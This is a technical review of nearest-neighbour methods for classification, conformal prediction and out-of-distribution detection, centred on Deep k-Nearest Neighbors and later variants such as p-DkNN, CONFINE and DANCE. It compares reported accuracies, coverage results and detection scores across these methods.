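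*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes predictions with higher credibility as more likely to be correct. Papernot and McDaniel expect the same and check it with reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against credibility. This is a reasonable expectation for ranking predictions on familiar data, but a credibility of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30% chance of being correct.

A credibility cut-off controls the rate of false alarms. Accepting only inputs with credibility above 0.05 keeps at least about 95% of familiar ones, much like the threshold used for FPR95. The theory doesn't predict how many unfamiliar inputs the cut-off will catch, which depends on their neighbours' labels.

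### Testing distances instead of counting labels

In *p-DkNN*, Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022), including Papernot, object that DkNN's uncertainty estimate is "not statistically well-founded". This seems too harsh for the prediction sets, which have the conformal guarantee apart from the missing +1 in the p-value formula, but it is a fairer criticism of credibility. DkNN calculates each p-value on the assumption that the candidate label is correct, so a high p-value means only that the data do not contradict the label, which is weak evidence that the label is correct.

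Their method, p-DkNN, reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that no class is closer to the input than the others, and abstains unless the distances provide significant evidence against this. A small p-value therefore supports a prediction in p-DkNN, whereas a large one does so in DkNN. The procedure runs as follows:

1. At each layer, find the input's k nearest neighbours among held-out validation examples, and group their Euclidean distances by class.
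2. Apply Welch's analysis of variance, which tests whether the classes' average distances differ without assuming that they have the same spread.
3. If they differ, compare every pair of classes with a t-test to find out which is closer. Five classes require ten comparisons. Each one also yields an effect size, the difference between the averages divided by the spread.
4. Correct the p-values for the number of tests, since some of many tests will look significant by chance.
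5. Average the p-values over the layers and double the result, then do the same over the competing classes.
6. If the smallest final p-value is below the chosen level, predict the class with the largest average effect size. Otherwise, abstain.
7. Abstain as well if the input lies too far outside the convex hull of the predicted class, which is the smallest convex region that contains all of the class's stored points.

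The doubling in step 5 accounts for dependence between the layers' p-values, which arises because the layers process the same input in sequence. Many standard ways of combining p-values would overstate the evidence here, but twice the average of several p-values is a valid p-value however they depend on each other. The doubling also makes the method cautious. With equal weights, doubling twice means that the corrected p-values must average below 0.0125 for the result to fall below 0.05.

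The hull check in step 7 catches inputs that are far from all the training data but clearly closer to one class than to the rest. Dziedzic and colleagues tested this on a network trained on three clusters of points in a plane. They set each method to accept 96.5% of ordinary points, then tried a new cluster centred ten units beyond one of the training clusters. A softmax threshold and DkNN accepted all of the new points, while p-DkNN's hull check rejected them all. For a cluster midway between two training clusters, DkNN accepted 99.9% of points, softmax 91.5% and p-DkNN none. Inconclusive p-values caused 53% of p-DkNN's rejections, and the hull check caused the rest.

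The advantage is smaller on images. Dziedzic and colleagues tested networks trained on four datasets, each with images from two unfamiliar sources, and set thresholds so that the methods accepted similar shares of ordinary images. p-DkNN accepted fewer unfamiliar images than DkNN in six of the eight comparisons, but more on house numbers. When the MNIST network received pictures of clothing, p-DkNN accepted 17.0% of them, DkNN 30.0%, and a plain softmax threshold only 6.8%. Softmax also beat both methods on the two traffic-sign comparisons. The extra statistics therefore usually improve on DkNN but don't reliably beat softmax.

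The method can also be too cautious on familiar data. Dziedzic and colleagues report that a strict version can reject 10% of ordinary MNIST digits, although the network classifies about 99% of them correctly. They make it less strict by giving more weight to the deeper layers. The method also needs a moderately large validation set whenever it makes predictions, and a small dataset may not have enough examples to set aside for one.

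### CONFINE: a ratio of distances at one layer

Huang, Lala and Jha (2024), in *CONFINE*, keep the conformal procedure and change the nonconformity score. Their method searches a single layer and divides two average cosine distances:

A(x, y) = (average distance to the k nearest examples with label y) / (average distance to the k nearest examples with other labels)

A ratio well below 1 means the input is much closer to class y than to anything else. Unlike DkNN's count, the ratio does not penalise a class for being rare, because the search finds k examples with label y wherever they are. This requires the class to have at least k stored examples. The ratio can also take many more values than a count, so ties are rare.

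Two tissue images from the medical dataset PathMNIST illustrate the scores. For an image of fat tissue, the nearest examples with the same label were about 0.03 away and those with other labels were more than 0.2 away. CONFINE classified it correctly with a credibility of 0.773. For an image of connective tissue around a tumour, both groups of neighbours were between about 0.12 and 0.17 away. CONFINE wrongly predicted "debris", but with a credibility of only 0.045. A prediction set with a low enough ε included the true label.

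The ratio still discards the overall distance. Distances of 0.03 and 0.2 give the same score as distances of 0.12 and 0.8, even though the second input is four times as far from the training data. An unfamiliar input can therefore look well supported if it is much closer to one class than to any other. The hull check in p-DkNN addresses this failure.

CONFINE removes misclassified training examples from the store. This doesn't harm the guarantee because the calibration set stays intact. It raised accuracy from 90.65% to 94.22% on PathMNIST and from 93.92% to 94.37% on CIFAR-10. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest test accuracy. They also tried to compare CONFINE with the original DkNN on six datasets, but DkNN ran out of memory on five. On the sixth, a set of sensor readings for diagnosing COVID-19, DkNN was 96.41% accurate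 and CONFINE 98.07%.

The guarantee can also fail when the distribution changes, as it did on PathMNIST, where the test images come from different patients than the training images. With representations from just before the final layer, the sets contained the true label much less often than the guaranteed rate. Coverage recovered when Huang and colleagues re-split all the images at random, so that the same patients could appear in both sets. The first result is more relevant to a clinic, because its future patients can't be included in the calibration set.

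Coverage can also be uneven between classes. On CIFAR-10, CONFINE reached the target in only four of the ten classes. Huang and colleagues then calculated each label's p-value from the calibration examples of that class alone, and all ten reached it. This gives a separate guarantee for every class, but leaves fewer examples for each, and slightly lowered the accuracy. (Their printed formula divides by the size of the whole calibration set. With ten equal classes that would limit every p-value to about 0.1, so the divisor should be the number of calibration examples in the class.)

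Vellore and Jha's method, CONFIDE, applies the same ratio to language models. On BoolQ, coverage over all questions was close to the target, but coverage for questions whose answer was "false" was far below it. Calibrating each class separately narrowed this gap but did not close it. If the calibration and test questions were exchangeable within each class, the gap should have vanished apart from chance, so that assumption may have failed here too.

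### Neighbours that set the threshold

Many conformal classifiers calculate nonconformity from softmax probabilities. A common score, APS, ranks the classes by probability and sums the probabilities from the top class down to the candidate label. A variant, RAPS, adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking, which keeps the sets small. These sets have the usual guarantee on familiar data, but Akhavan Attar and colleagues point out that they can be deceptively small for an unfamiliar input with high softmax confidence.

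Neighbourhood conformal prediction keeps the softmax-based score but uses neighbours to set the threshold. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification of Deep Classifiers via Neighborhood Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh, Belkhouja and colleagues, 2023) finds the new input's nearest calibration examples by their representations and weights each in proportion to exp(−distance/λ), where λ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The weighted scores of these neighbours determine the threshold for that input, whereas ordinary conformal prediction uses one threshold for every input. An input among easy examples gets a lower threshold, and so a smaller prediction set, than one among difficult examples. The neighbours' labels are used only to compute their scores, so a label gains no support from being common among the neighbours.

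For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with a 90% target, the average APS set shrank from 13.24 labels to 6.44, and the average RAPS set from 2.94 to 2.54. Part of the reduction came from bringing coverage closer to the target, from 93.8% to 90.2% with APS and from 91.8% to 90.4% with RAPS. Ghosh and colleagues prove that sets can be smaller when the representations group the classes into well-separated clusters. In their tests on CIFAR-100, the sets shrank as training improved the clustering.

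### A recent comparison of neighbour scores

In *DANCE*, Feng, Reich and colleagues (2026) compare several of these approaches on 11 image datasets. They start with representations from CLIP ViT-B/16, a network trained to match images with captions, and adapt them to each dataset. They fit a model that predicts labels from the similarity between images, measure which directions in the representation most affect its predictions, and stretch the space along those directions. They repeat this several times, then search for neighbours in the stretched space.

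DANCE combines two nonconformity scores. The first is the rank at which the candidate label first appears among the neighbours. If the threshold from the calibration set is 6, the prediction set for this score contains every label found among the six nearest neighbours. The second score compares the similarity of the best neighbour carrying the candidate label with that of the other neighbours. The final set contains only labels that pass both tests, and the permitted error rate is split between them. For a 5% error rate, the split might be 2% and 3%.

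The comparison includes a one-layer version of DkNN, which counts labels among 75 neighbours in the same adapted space. These are averages over the 11 datasets with a 95% target:

| Method | Labels per set | Coverage (%) | Class-by-class coverage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DANCE | 4.96 | 96.3 | 5.364 |
| DANCE, rank score only | 4.77 | 95.8 | 5.785 |
| DANCE, similarity score only | 8.20 | 96.5 | 5.346 |
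| One-layer DkNN | 7.50 | 96.7 | 5.265 |
| RAPS on adapted scores | 5.29 | 95.2 | 5.979 |
| Neighbourhood conformal prediction | 5.81 | 95.8 | 5.721 |

One-layer DkNN met the target but needed about 50% more labels than DANCE. The small number of stored images per class probably contributed. On ImageNet, Feng and colleagues had about 20 images per class to search, so at least 55 of the 75 neighbours had the wrong label. Any label absent from the neighbours has the maximum score of 75. If more than 5% of the calibration images also score 75, all the absent labels enter the set together. The rank score avoids much of this problem because it needs only one neighbour with the right label.

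DkNN had the smallest class-by-class error, which is the average gap, in percentage points, between each class's coverage and 95%. Its large sets may explain a good deal of this result. The measure counts coverage above the target as an error too, but a class can exceed 95% by at most 5 points, so a method that always returned every label would score exactly 5, better than any method in the table. With a 90% target, where returning every label would score 10, DkNN's error was 8.799. DANCE had a lower error, 8.442, and used 2.49 labels per set to DkNN's 4.26.

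The experiment also uses data differently from the original DkNN. Feng and colleagues search for neighbours in the calibration set itself, leaving out each calibration image when they compute its score, whereas Papernot and McDaniel search the training data and keep the calibration examples separate. The formal guarantee requires that separation, because otherwise the calibration images help define the scores they are used to check. Feng and colleagues repeated the DANCE tests on three datasets with separate data and found similar results. On ImageNet with a 95% target, coverage was 95.3% either way, and the average set had 10.09 labels with separate data and 10.75 without. They did not report the same check for one-layer DkNN.

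## Accuracy and reliability on data like the training set

On small networks, replacing softmax with neighbour lookup barely changes accuracy. On the best large image models, it costs roughly one to three percentage points. Papernot and McDaniel compared softmax and DkNN using the same trained networks:

| Dataset | Softmax accuracy (%) | DkNN accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2 | 99.1 |
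| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.4 | 93.6 |

The loss on MNIST amounts to about nine of the 9,250 test digits. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, rebuilt the MNIST version with the same network design and the same k, and accuracy fell further, from 99.24% to 98.83%. That is 38 more mistakes, an increase of about half. They also tried nearest neighbours on the raw pixels, which gave 95.74%, or more than three times as many errors as DkNN. So accuracy depends much more on the network's representations than on the choice between softmax and lookup.

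Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They tested an LSTM, which is a type of recurrent network, and a convolutional network on five tasks:

| Task | LSTM: softmax / DkNN (%) | Convolutional: softmax / DkNN (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of film reviews) | 86.7 / 86.6 | 85.7 / 85.8 |
| CR (sentiment of customer reviews) | 82.7 / 82.5 | 83.3 / 83.4 |
| TREC (topic of a question) | 91.5 / 91.3 | 92.8 / 92.4 |
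| MPQA (positive or negative opinion) | 88.9 / 88.6 | 89.1 / 88.7 |
| SUBJ (subjective or objective) | 94.8 / 94.9 | 93.5 / 93.1 |

No difference exceeds 0.4 points, but DkNN is lower in seven of the ten comparisons, and by 0.17 points on average over all ten. On SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the LSTM scored 81.2% with softmax and 81.0% with DkNN. DkNN may cause a small but real loss of accuracy. The setup favours close agreement between the two methods because the neighbour search starts only after the network has done a good deal of processing. If Wallace and colleagues stored the network's own predictions as labels, as their description suggests, the neighbours' labels would also tend to match the network's predictions.

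### Why accuracy survives

A softmax classifier already depends on similarity to the training examples, though this is hard to see from its weights. Schlegel and colleagues review a classic result about linear layers trained by gradient descent. Each training step adds a term to the layer's weights, so the finished layer's output for a representation q is

y = W_0 q + Σ_t v_t ⟨x_t, q⟩

Here W_0 is the initial weights, x_t is the layer's input at training step t, and v_t is the correction that gradient descent made at that step. In a softmax classifier with the usual loss, v_t raises the score of the example's true class and lowers the scores of the others, and the correction is larger when the network was more wrong. Apart from the initial weights, the class scores are therefore a weighted vote of all the training examples, with weights that depend on their similarity to the input. DkNN gives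 one vote to each of the k closest examples and none to the rest. (The stored examples also differ slightly, because x_t is the representation at step t and DkNN stores the final one.)

The nearest neighbours' vote agrees with the network's linear output layer if the examples of each class lie close together and far from other classes. The linear layer can also classify inputs correctly when the classes are less clearly grouped. Suppose one coordinate of a representation reveals the class and a hundred others record lighting and background. A linear layer can learn to ignore the hundred, but a distance includes all of them, so the nearest neighbours will mostly share the input's lighting instead of its class.

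In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of image model on ImageNet without labels, then tested nearest neighbours and a linear layer on the frozen representations. The first kind follows DINOv3, which trains a network to give matching outputs for different views of the same picture. With this kind, nearest neighbours reached 82.17% accuracy and the linear layer 83.40%. The second kind, a masked autoencoder, learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. Here nearest neighbours reached only 31.40%, against 60.28% for the linear layer. The linear layer also had access to features of image patches, which may explain some of that gap.

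Linear and nearest-neighbour accuracy can move in opposite directions. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also trained a larger masked autoencoder by starting with a shallow network and adding layers during training. With one version of this method, linear accuracy rose from 66.25% to 68.05%, while nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 36.59% to 34.60%.

Papernot and McDaniel trained their networks on class labels, which tends to make the late layers group examples by class. Those layers can then decide the vote. In the four-layer MNIST network, if all the neighbours from two layers have the same label, that label gets 150 of the 300 votes, so the other two layers can at most produce a tie.

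### Large pretrained image models

The 2018 tests used networks that were small even then, and datasets with at most 43 classes. Tests of large pretrained models on ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a better guide to current practice. Users usually freeze these models and add either a trained linear layer or a store of labelled images.

Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) took the second approach with DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) give nearest-neighbour results for newer models in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, and *DINOv3* (2025) has linear-layer results for two of them. One of those two, SigLIP 2, was trained on images paired with text.

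| Model | Nearest neighbours (%) | Linear layer (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 | 83.5 | 86.3 | 2.8 |
| DINOv3-style ViT-L, trained on ImageNet only | 82.2 | 83.4 | 1.2 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | 85.4 | 88.4 | 3.0 |
| SigLIP 2, g | 86.4 | 89.1 | 2.7 |

The gaps for the last two models are approximate because the two accuracies come from different papers and may have been measured at different image resolutions. Ranzinger and colleagues found that DINOv3's nearest-neighbour accuracy peaked at around 192 to 256 pixels and fell at higher resolutions, whereas the linear-layer tests used images of about 512 pixels. The true gaps could be somewhat smaller.

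The highest nearest-neighbour accuracy that Ranzinger and colleagues report is 86.59%, for their own C-RADIOv4-H, which was trained to imitate several other models. This is slightly higher than the accuracy of a linear layer on DINOv2 ViT-L/14, so a better representation can make up for the accuracy lost by using lookup. A larger model doesn't always have a better representation, since a DINOv3 model with 841 million parameters reached 85.77%, slightly more than the version with 7 billion.

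The neighbours also contain more information than a vote uses. In Geirhos and colleagues' tests with the best model, the 100 nearest neighbours included the true label for almost 98% of images, so most errors came from combining the labels, not from the search. The researchers then gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that handles both images and text, each test image with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels. With the neighbours, Gemini's accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 69.6% without them and 86.3% for the linear layer.

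Lookup has an advantage when the list of classes changes. Geirhos and colleagues added labelled images of 64 new classes to the store without further training. Accuracy on the new classes was about 87%, and accuracy on ImageNet changed by at most 0.04 points. A linear layer would have needed retraining to output the new labels.

Accuracy depends on storing many images. With one image per class, the DINOv2 model misclassified 41% of test images. With about 70,000 images, roughly 5% of the training set, it did about as well as a much smaller DINOv2 model did with the full set, so its accuracy was near 79%. Discarding stored images evidently hurts classification more than it hurts the detection of unfamiliar images, which Sun and colleagues could do about as well after discarding 99% of their store.

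Lookup can also lose more accuracy than a linear layer on harder photographs of the same classes. On ImageNet-V2, a second test set collected to resemble the original, the DINOv2 model scored 78.0% with a linear layer and 75.6% with lookup among stored ImageNet images. On ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, it scored 71.3% with the linear layer and 58.8% with lookup. On sketches, lookup scored higher, with 61.5% compared to 59.3% for the linear layer.

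### Where lookup can lose accuracy

The large-model tests search for neighbours in a single late representation, while DkNN gives every layer an equal vote. In a 24-layer network with k = 75, two unanimous late layers supply only 150 of the 1,800 votes. The early layers will often spread their votes over many classes, which does little harm, but they do more harm when they consistently favour one wrong class. The near-equal accuracies of small networks therefore don't show that an all-layer vote would work as well in a deep network.

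Even at a single layer, counting too many neighbours can reduce accuracy. In Geirhos and colleagues' tests with equal votes, accuracy fell from 83.2% at k = 10 to 81.4% at k = 100, close to the 81.1% from copying the label of the single nearest neighbour. An average ImageNet class has about 1,280 training images, so the drop can't be explained by a shortage of images in the right class. More distant neighbours are less likely to have the right label, especially when there are many similar classes. Weighting each neighbour by 1/(2 + rank) nearly removed the problem, with 83.5% at k = 10 and 83.3% at k = 100, but DkNN doesn't use this kind of weighting.

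A rare class can also lose the vote if it has fewer than k/2 stored examples, even when all of them are the input's closest neighbours. CONFINE avoids this by comparing distances class by class. Geirhos and colleagues tested a method of this kind on photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species, with 50 stored images for every species except one, which they treated as newly discovered. For each candidate group, the method compared the distances from the new photograph to the group's images with the distances among those images, to see whether they were similar. Accuracy for the new species improved substantially with the first five to ten stored images. With no stored images of that species, the method still chose the right genus 35.2% of the time.

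Random labelling mistakes harm lookup less than consistent ones. If a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, an input surrounded by 75 examples of its own class still gets about 67 correct votes. But if annotators consistently confuse two breeds of dog, the neighbours' labels will contain the same error. A linear layer trained on those labels would learn the error too, but stored labels are easier to correct than a trained layer.

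Geirhos and colleagues used each ImageNet training image as a query and counted how often each stored image contributed to a wrong decision. Deleting the 26,257 images that did so most often raised accuracy with equal votes only from 83.2% to 83.3%. Reducing the weight of unreliable images instead raised it to 83.6%. An image that had contributed to ten wrong decisions kept 16% of its vote. Adding rank weighting raised accuracy to 84.1%. These figures are slightly optimistic because they use the k that scored best on the validation images for each method.

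High accuracy can come from the wrong kind of similarity. Isselmann, Göksu and colleagues (2026) classified microscope images of single cells by their neighbours in *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization*, and attributed a substantial part of the success to technical rather than biological similarity.

### Reliability diagrams

A useful score should also be lower for wrong predictions than for right ones. To check this, Papernot and McDaniel drew reliability diagrams of softmax confidence and credibility for all three datasets, grouping the test inputs into bins by score. They treat the diagonal as ideal, so about 65% of predictions with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 should be correct.

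*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* acknowledges that softmax confidence looks better calibrated than credibility at first, because its reliability diagrams are closer to the diagonal. However, the paper notes that softmax gives nearly all test inputs a confidence above 0.8. Credibility uses more of its range on datasets like SVHN, which has more images that are difficult to classify.

This reply is weak, because an accurate classifier should usually be confident. A calibrated classifier that is right 99.2% of the time, as on MNIST, has an average confidence of 0.992, which is 0.008 short of certainty. Each prediction with a confidence below 0.8 is more than 0.2 short, so at most 4% of predictions can be that low. For SVHN, where the accuracy is 90.6%, the same calculation allows up to 47% of predictions below 0.8 but doesn't require any.

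Credibility is a p-value, and p-values spread out however accurate the classifier is, so their spread isn't evidence of better uncertainty estimates either. On the diagonal of a reliability diagram, average credibility would equal accuracy, but in Sitawarin and Wagner's replication, DkNN classified 98.8% of unaltered MNIST digits correctly with an average credibility of 0.66.

A fairer test is whether credibility ranks wrong predictions below right ones. If a postal service can have staff recheck 5% of its automatic readings, it needs the score that places the most mistakes in that 5%, whatever the numerical values are. Bars that rise from left to right are a good sign, but the 2018 diagrams for credibility and softmax confidence have different numbers of inputs in each bin, so they don't show which score is better for finding errors on familiar data. That requires comparing the two scores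 directly at the same rejection rate, as in work on error detectors such as the trust score.

More recent evidence suggests that the neighbours' votes estimate accuracy well without being converted to p-values. For three sizes of DINOv2, Geirhos and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of an image's 100 nearest neighbours that had the most common label. This count, which is conformity at a single layer, was well calibrated, so a prediction with 80 votes out of 100 was right roughly 80% of the time. The softmax confidence of a linear layer was also well calibrated. Conformity looks more suitable than credibility for estimating the probability of being right on familiar images, but it has no clear advantage over softmax. It may also lose its calibration when early layers contribute votes, because their neighbours disagree more even for easy images.

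### Mislabelled test images

When DkNN appears to misclassify an image with high credibility, the dataset's label may be wrong. Papernot and McDaniel searched the MNIST and SVHN test sets for images where DkNN's label was highly credible but differed from the official one. Their examples include a 4 labelled as a 9 and a 5 labelled as a 1. Others are ambiguous, such as a digit that the writer seems to have corrected from a 5 to a 0. Two house-number images are labelled with a partly visible digit at the left edge instead of the digit in the centre. The same search on traffic signs found no mislabelled images.

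These few clear examples show that the search can find wrong labels, but not what share of the flagged images had them, or whether a search for confident softmax errors would have found the same images. Lookup does make the flagged images easier to check, because a person can compare each one with its neighbours. But the search will miss a wrong test label if the training set contains the same mistake many times, because the neighbours will support that label.

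Geirhos and colleagues looked at neighbours in a similar way on ImageNet-A. In four randomly selected errors, the neighbours looked reasonable. Some predictions that seemed strange at first made sense given the images, such as a type of fence for a picture labelled "teddy bear". The researchers therefore question some of the dataset's labels.

Faulty labels also make both kinds of classifier look less accurate than they are. On ImageNet-ReaL, which has revised labels for ImageNet's validation images, the DINOv2 model's accuracy rises from 86.3% to 89.5% with a linear layer and from 83.5% to 87.1% with lookup. The gap between them shrinks only from 2.8 points to 2.4, so errors in the original labels account for a small part of lookup's lower accuracy.

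## Unfamiliar inputs: agreement among neighbours and distance to them

Papernot and McDaniel tested credibility on two kinds of unfamiliar image. They gave their MNIST network pictures from NotMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in computer fonts, and they gave their house-number network the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They also rotated each network's own test images by 45 degrees. Papernot and McDaniel report these averages:

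| Network | Input | Average credibility (%) | Average softmax confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 6 | 33 |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 9 | 31 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 15 | 52 |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 18 | 33 |

Credibility is lower than softmax confidence in every row, which Papernot and McDaniel take as evidence that it is better calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. (Their introduction puts credibility below 10% on such inputs, but that is true only of the two MNIST tests.)

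The comparison is weak because credibility and softmax confidence are different quantities. With ten classes, softmax confidence can't be lower than 10%, while credibility can be 0. Squaring every softmax confidence would lower the average without changing the order of the inputs, so the AUROC would stay the same. A score detects unfamiliar inputs well if it ranks them below familiar ones, and an average over the unfamiliar inputs alone doesn't measure that.

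In Sitawarin and Wagner's replication, ordinary digits had an average credibility of 0.66, and about 55% of them scored between 0.9 and 1. An average of 0.06 for letters is therefore a large drop. But softmax confidence also drops a lot. Papernot and McDaniel found it above 0.8 for nearly all ordinary test images, and it averaged 0.33 on the letters. These averages don't show which score better separates letters from digits.

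An average also doesn't show how the scores vary. The letters' average credibility of 0.06 could mean that every letter scored 0.06, in which case a cut-off of 0.1 would reject them all. It could also mean that 59% scored just over 0.1 and the rest almost nothing, in which case the same cut-off would accept most of them. The CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 0.15, so a cut-off of 0.1 might reject none of them. The cut-off also rejects some familiar inputs. In the replication, it reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, evidently because Sitawarin and Wagner counted rejected digits as errors.

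A fairer test sets each method's threshold to accept a similar share of ordinary images. When Dziedzic and colleagues did this for an MNIST network, DkNN accepted more than four times as many clothing pictures as softmax did. This result covers only one pair of datasets, but it goes against the impression from the averages.

It is also debatable whether a classifier should treat rotated digits as unfamiliar, since a 0 turned by 45 degrees is still a 0. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, distinguish images of new classes from altered images of known ones. In their "full-spectrum" tests, a detector should accept the altered images, such as a blurry picture of a dog. They found these tests considerably harder for all current methods. Low credibility on a rotated digit is useful if the network is likely to misread it, but it doesn't mean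 that the digit belongs to no known class.

### When distant neighbours agree

The nonconformity formula uses only the neighbours' labels, not their distances from the input. If all 300 neighbours of an input are 7s, the nonconformity of "7" is 0. Every calibration score is at least 0, so the p-value of "7" and the credibility are both 1. These values are the same whether the neighbours are nearly identical to the input or have almost nothing in common with it.

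At a single layer, distant neighbours can easily agree. Suppose an input's representation lies at distance R from the origin in the direction of a unit vector u. Its squared Euclidean distance from a stored vector z is

‖Ru − z‖² = R² − 2R⟨u, z⟩ + ‖z‖²

The first term is the same for every stored vector. As R grows, the second term outweighs the third, so the nearest neighbours are the stored vectors that extend furthest in the direction u. If one class extends furthest in that direction, all the neighbours will come from it. With cosine similarity, which DkNN uses, R has no effect on the ranking. In both cases the neighbours stop changing as the representation moves outwards, so a unanimous vote stays unanimous. Softmax confidence in a ReLU network has a similar flaw, since it rises towards 1 along almost any line away from the training data.

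Dziedzic and colleagues' toy problem is an example of this failure. They placed a new cluster of points well beyond one of the training clusters, and DkNN accepted every point in it.

DkNN has some protection because it adds up the votes from all layers. The early layers don't separate the classes well, so an unfamiliar image will usually have neighbours with several labels there, even if its neighbours in the last layer agree. An input whose neighbours are unanimous across all layers has a credibility of 1. The average credibility of the letters in 2018 was 6%, so at most 6% of them had unanimous neighbours. Likewise, at most 9% of the rotated digits, 15% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 18% of the rotated house numbers did. The true shares are probably lower, because inputs with partial agreement also raise the average.

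These limits apply to two small networks and don't apply to a version that searches only the last layer. Training on class labels groups images of the same class together in that layer, so an unfamiliar image near the edge of one group could easily have 75 neighbours with the same label.

Agreement can also come from hubs, which are stored examples that are neighbours of very many inputs. Hubs are a general problem in spaces with many dimensions. A stored vector that points in roughly the average direction of the data has a fairly high cosine similarity to almost everything, so it appears in many lists of neighbours. With 9,250 test digits and k = 75, each layer's lists have 693,750 places for 60,000 stored examples, an average of about 12 each, but a hub might fill hundreds. If an unfamiliar input resembles nothing in particular, hubs could dominate its list, and if they happen to share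 a label, the vote will look well supported.

Nobody seems to have published counts of hubs in DkNN's stores, although counting them would be easy. The nearest evidence is from ImageNet tests by Geirhos and colleagues, where deleting the stored images that most often contributed to wrong decisions barely changed accuracy. This suggests that harmful hubs are not a serious problem for familiar photographs, though they could be for unfamiliar ones.

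### Comparing agreement with distance

Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, tested a score based on agreement and a score based on distance on the same networks. The distance score is the average cosine distance to the ten nearest training images in the last hidden layer. For agreement, they averaged the softmax probabilities of those ten images and took the cross-entropy between the test image's probabilities and this average:

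H = −Σ_c p_c(x) log p̄_c

Here p_c(x) is the test image's probability for class c, and p̄_c is the neighbours' average. The score is low when the image and its neighbours are confident about the same class. These are the AUROC values, in percent, for a ResNet-50 network:

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Agreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 93.9 |
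| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| MNIST | Roman numerals | 98.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Roman numerals | MNIST | 87.5 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| MNIST | Clothing | 98.3 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| Clothing | MNIST | 73.7 | 76.8 | 94.5 |

Distance was at least slightly better than agreement in every case, and agreement was better than softmax confidence. The order was the same for all six pairs when Kuan and Mueller used a Swin Transformer, a more accurate network. The advantage of distance was largest where softmax did worst. For a clothing classifier given digits, agreement raised AUROC by 3 points over softmax, and distance raised it by 21.

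Agreement was also little better than the entropy of the image's own softmax probabilities, which can be computed without neighbours. Agreement was ahead in nine of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than 3 points. This makes sense because the network computes its probabilities from the last hidden layer, so images that are close together in that layer have similar probabilities. Averaging the neighbours' probabilities therefore gives mostly the same information as the image's own. Kuan and Mueller also tried appending the probabilities to the representation before measuring distance, and the results hardly changed.

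This is only indirect evidence about DkNN, which counts true labels over several layers. True labels contain information that the network's probabilities don't, and neighbours in the early layers may disagree even when those in the last layer agree. Still, the test supports the point from the formula that distance contains a lot of information about unfamiliarity which agreement leaves out.

Distance has the opposite weakness. A scrawled digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 may have close neighbours of both classes, so a distance score would not flag it. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both weaknesses with "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. A score for ambiguity between the classes was high along the boundary but low in regions far outside the training data. A score for low density was high outside the crescents but missed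 errors near the boundary.

The reason is visible in their formulas. They estimate how dense class c is around an input from r_c, the distance to one of the nearest examples of that class:

f(z | c) = η / (V_d · r_c^d)

Here d is the number of dimensions, V_d is a constant, and η is the share of the class that lies within r_c, set to the same value for every class. For two classes of equal size, the odds of the first against the second are (r_2/r_1)^d. In two dimensions, distances of 0.3 and 0.4 give odds of 1.78 to 1, and so do distances of 3 and 4. The odds depend only on the ratio of the distances, not on their overall size, and CONFINE's score has the same flaw.

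Li and colleagues combine the two scores to decide which unlabelled inputs people should label first to find a network's mistakes. They compared the combination with 23 other methods on image and text data, some of it corrupted or adversarial, and it ranked first in 14 of 18 cases and second in the other four. Their goal was to find misclassified inputs, which include ambiguous ones, so the result doesn't show that ambiguity helps to detect new classes.

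### The distance to the k-th neighbour

The best-known distance score is the one that Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022. Its steps are simple:

1. Run every training example through the network, take its representation from the last hidden layer, and divide the vector by its own length. Every stored vector then has length one.
2. Do the same for the new input, which gives a unit vector z*.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance from z* to the stored vectors and sort the distances. The score r_k is the k-th smallest.
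4. Flag the input as unfamiliar if r_k is above a threshold.

Setting the threshold requires only familiar data. A user who wants to accept 95% of familiar inputs computes r_k for a set of them and uses the 95th percentile as the threshold. The inputs in this set should be held-out examples, because a training example's nearest neighbour in the store is itself, at distance zero.

The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. If an input's cosine similarity to its k-th neighbour is 0.9, the distance between them is √0.2, or about 0.45. If the similarity is 0.2, the distance is √1.6, or about 1.26. With a distance threshold of 0.8, the detector accepts the first input and flags the second. Unit vectors can be up to 2 apart, but ReLU activations are never negative, so their cosine similarity can't be below 0 and their distance can't exceed √2, or about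 1.41. A distance of 1.26 is therefore close to the maximum.

The neighbours' labels do not affect the result. The detector flags the second input even if all its neighbours have the same label, the case DkNN gets wrong, and accepts the first even if its neighbours have ten different labels.

The softmax layer still chooses the class, and the detector uses distance only to determine whether to trust that prediction. Adding the detector therefore leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged, whereas DkNN replaces the softmax prediction and can lose accuracy.

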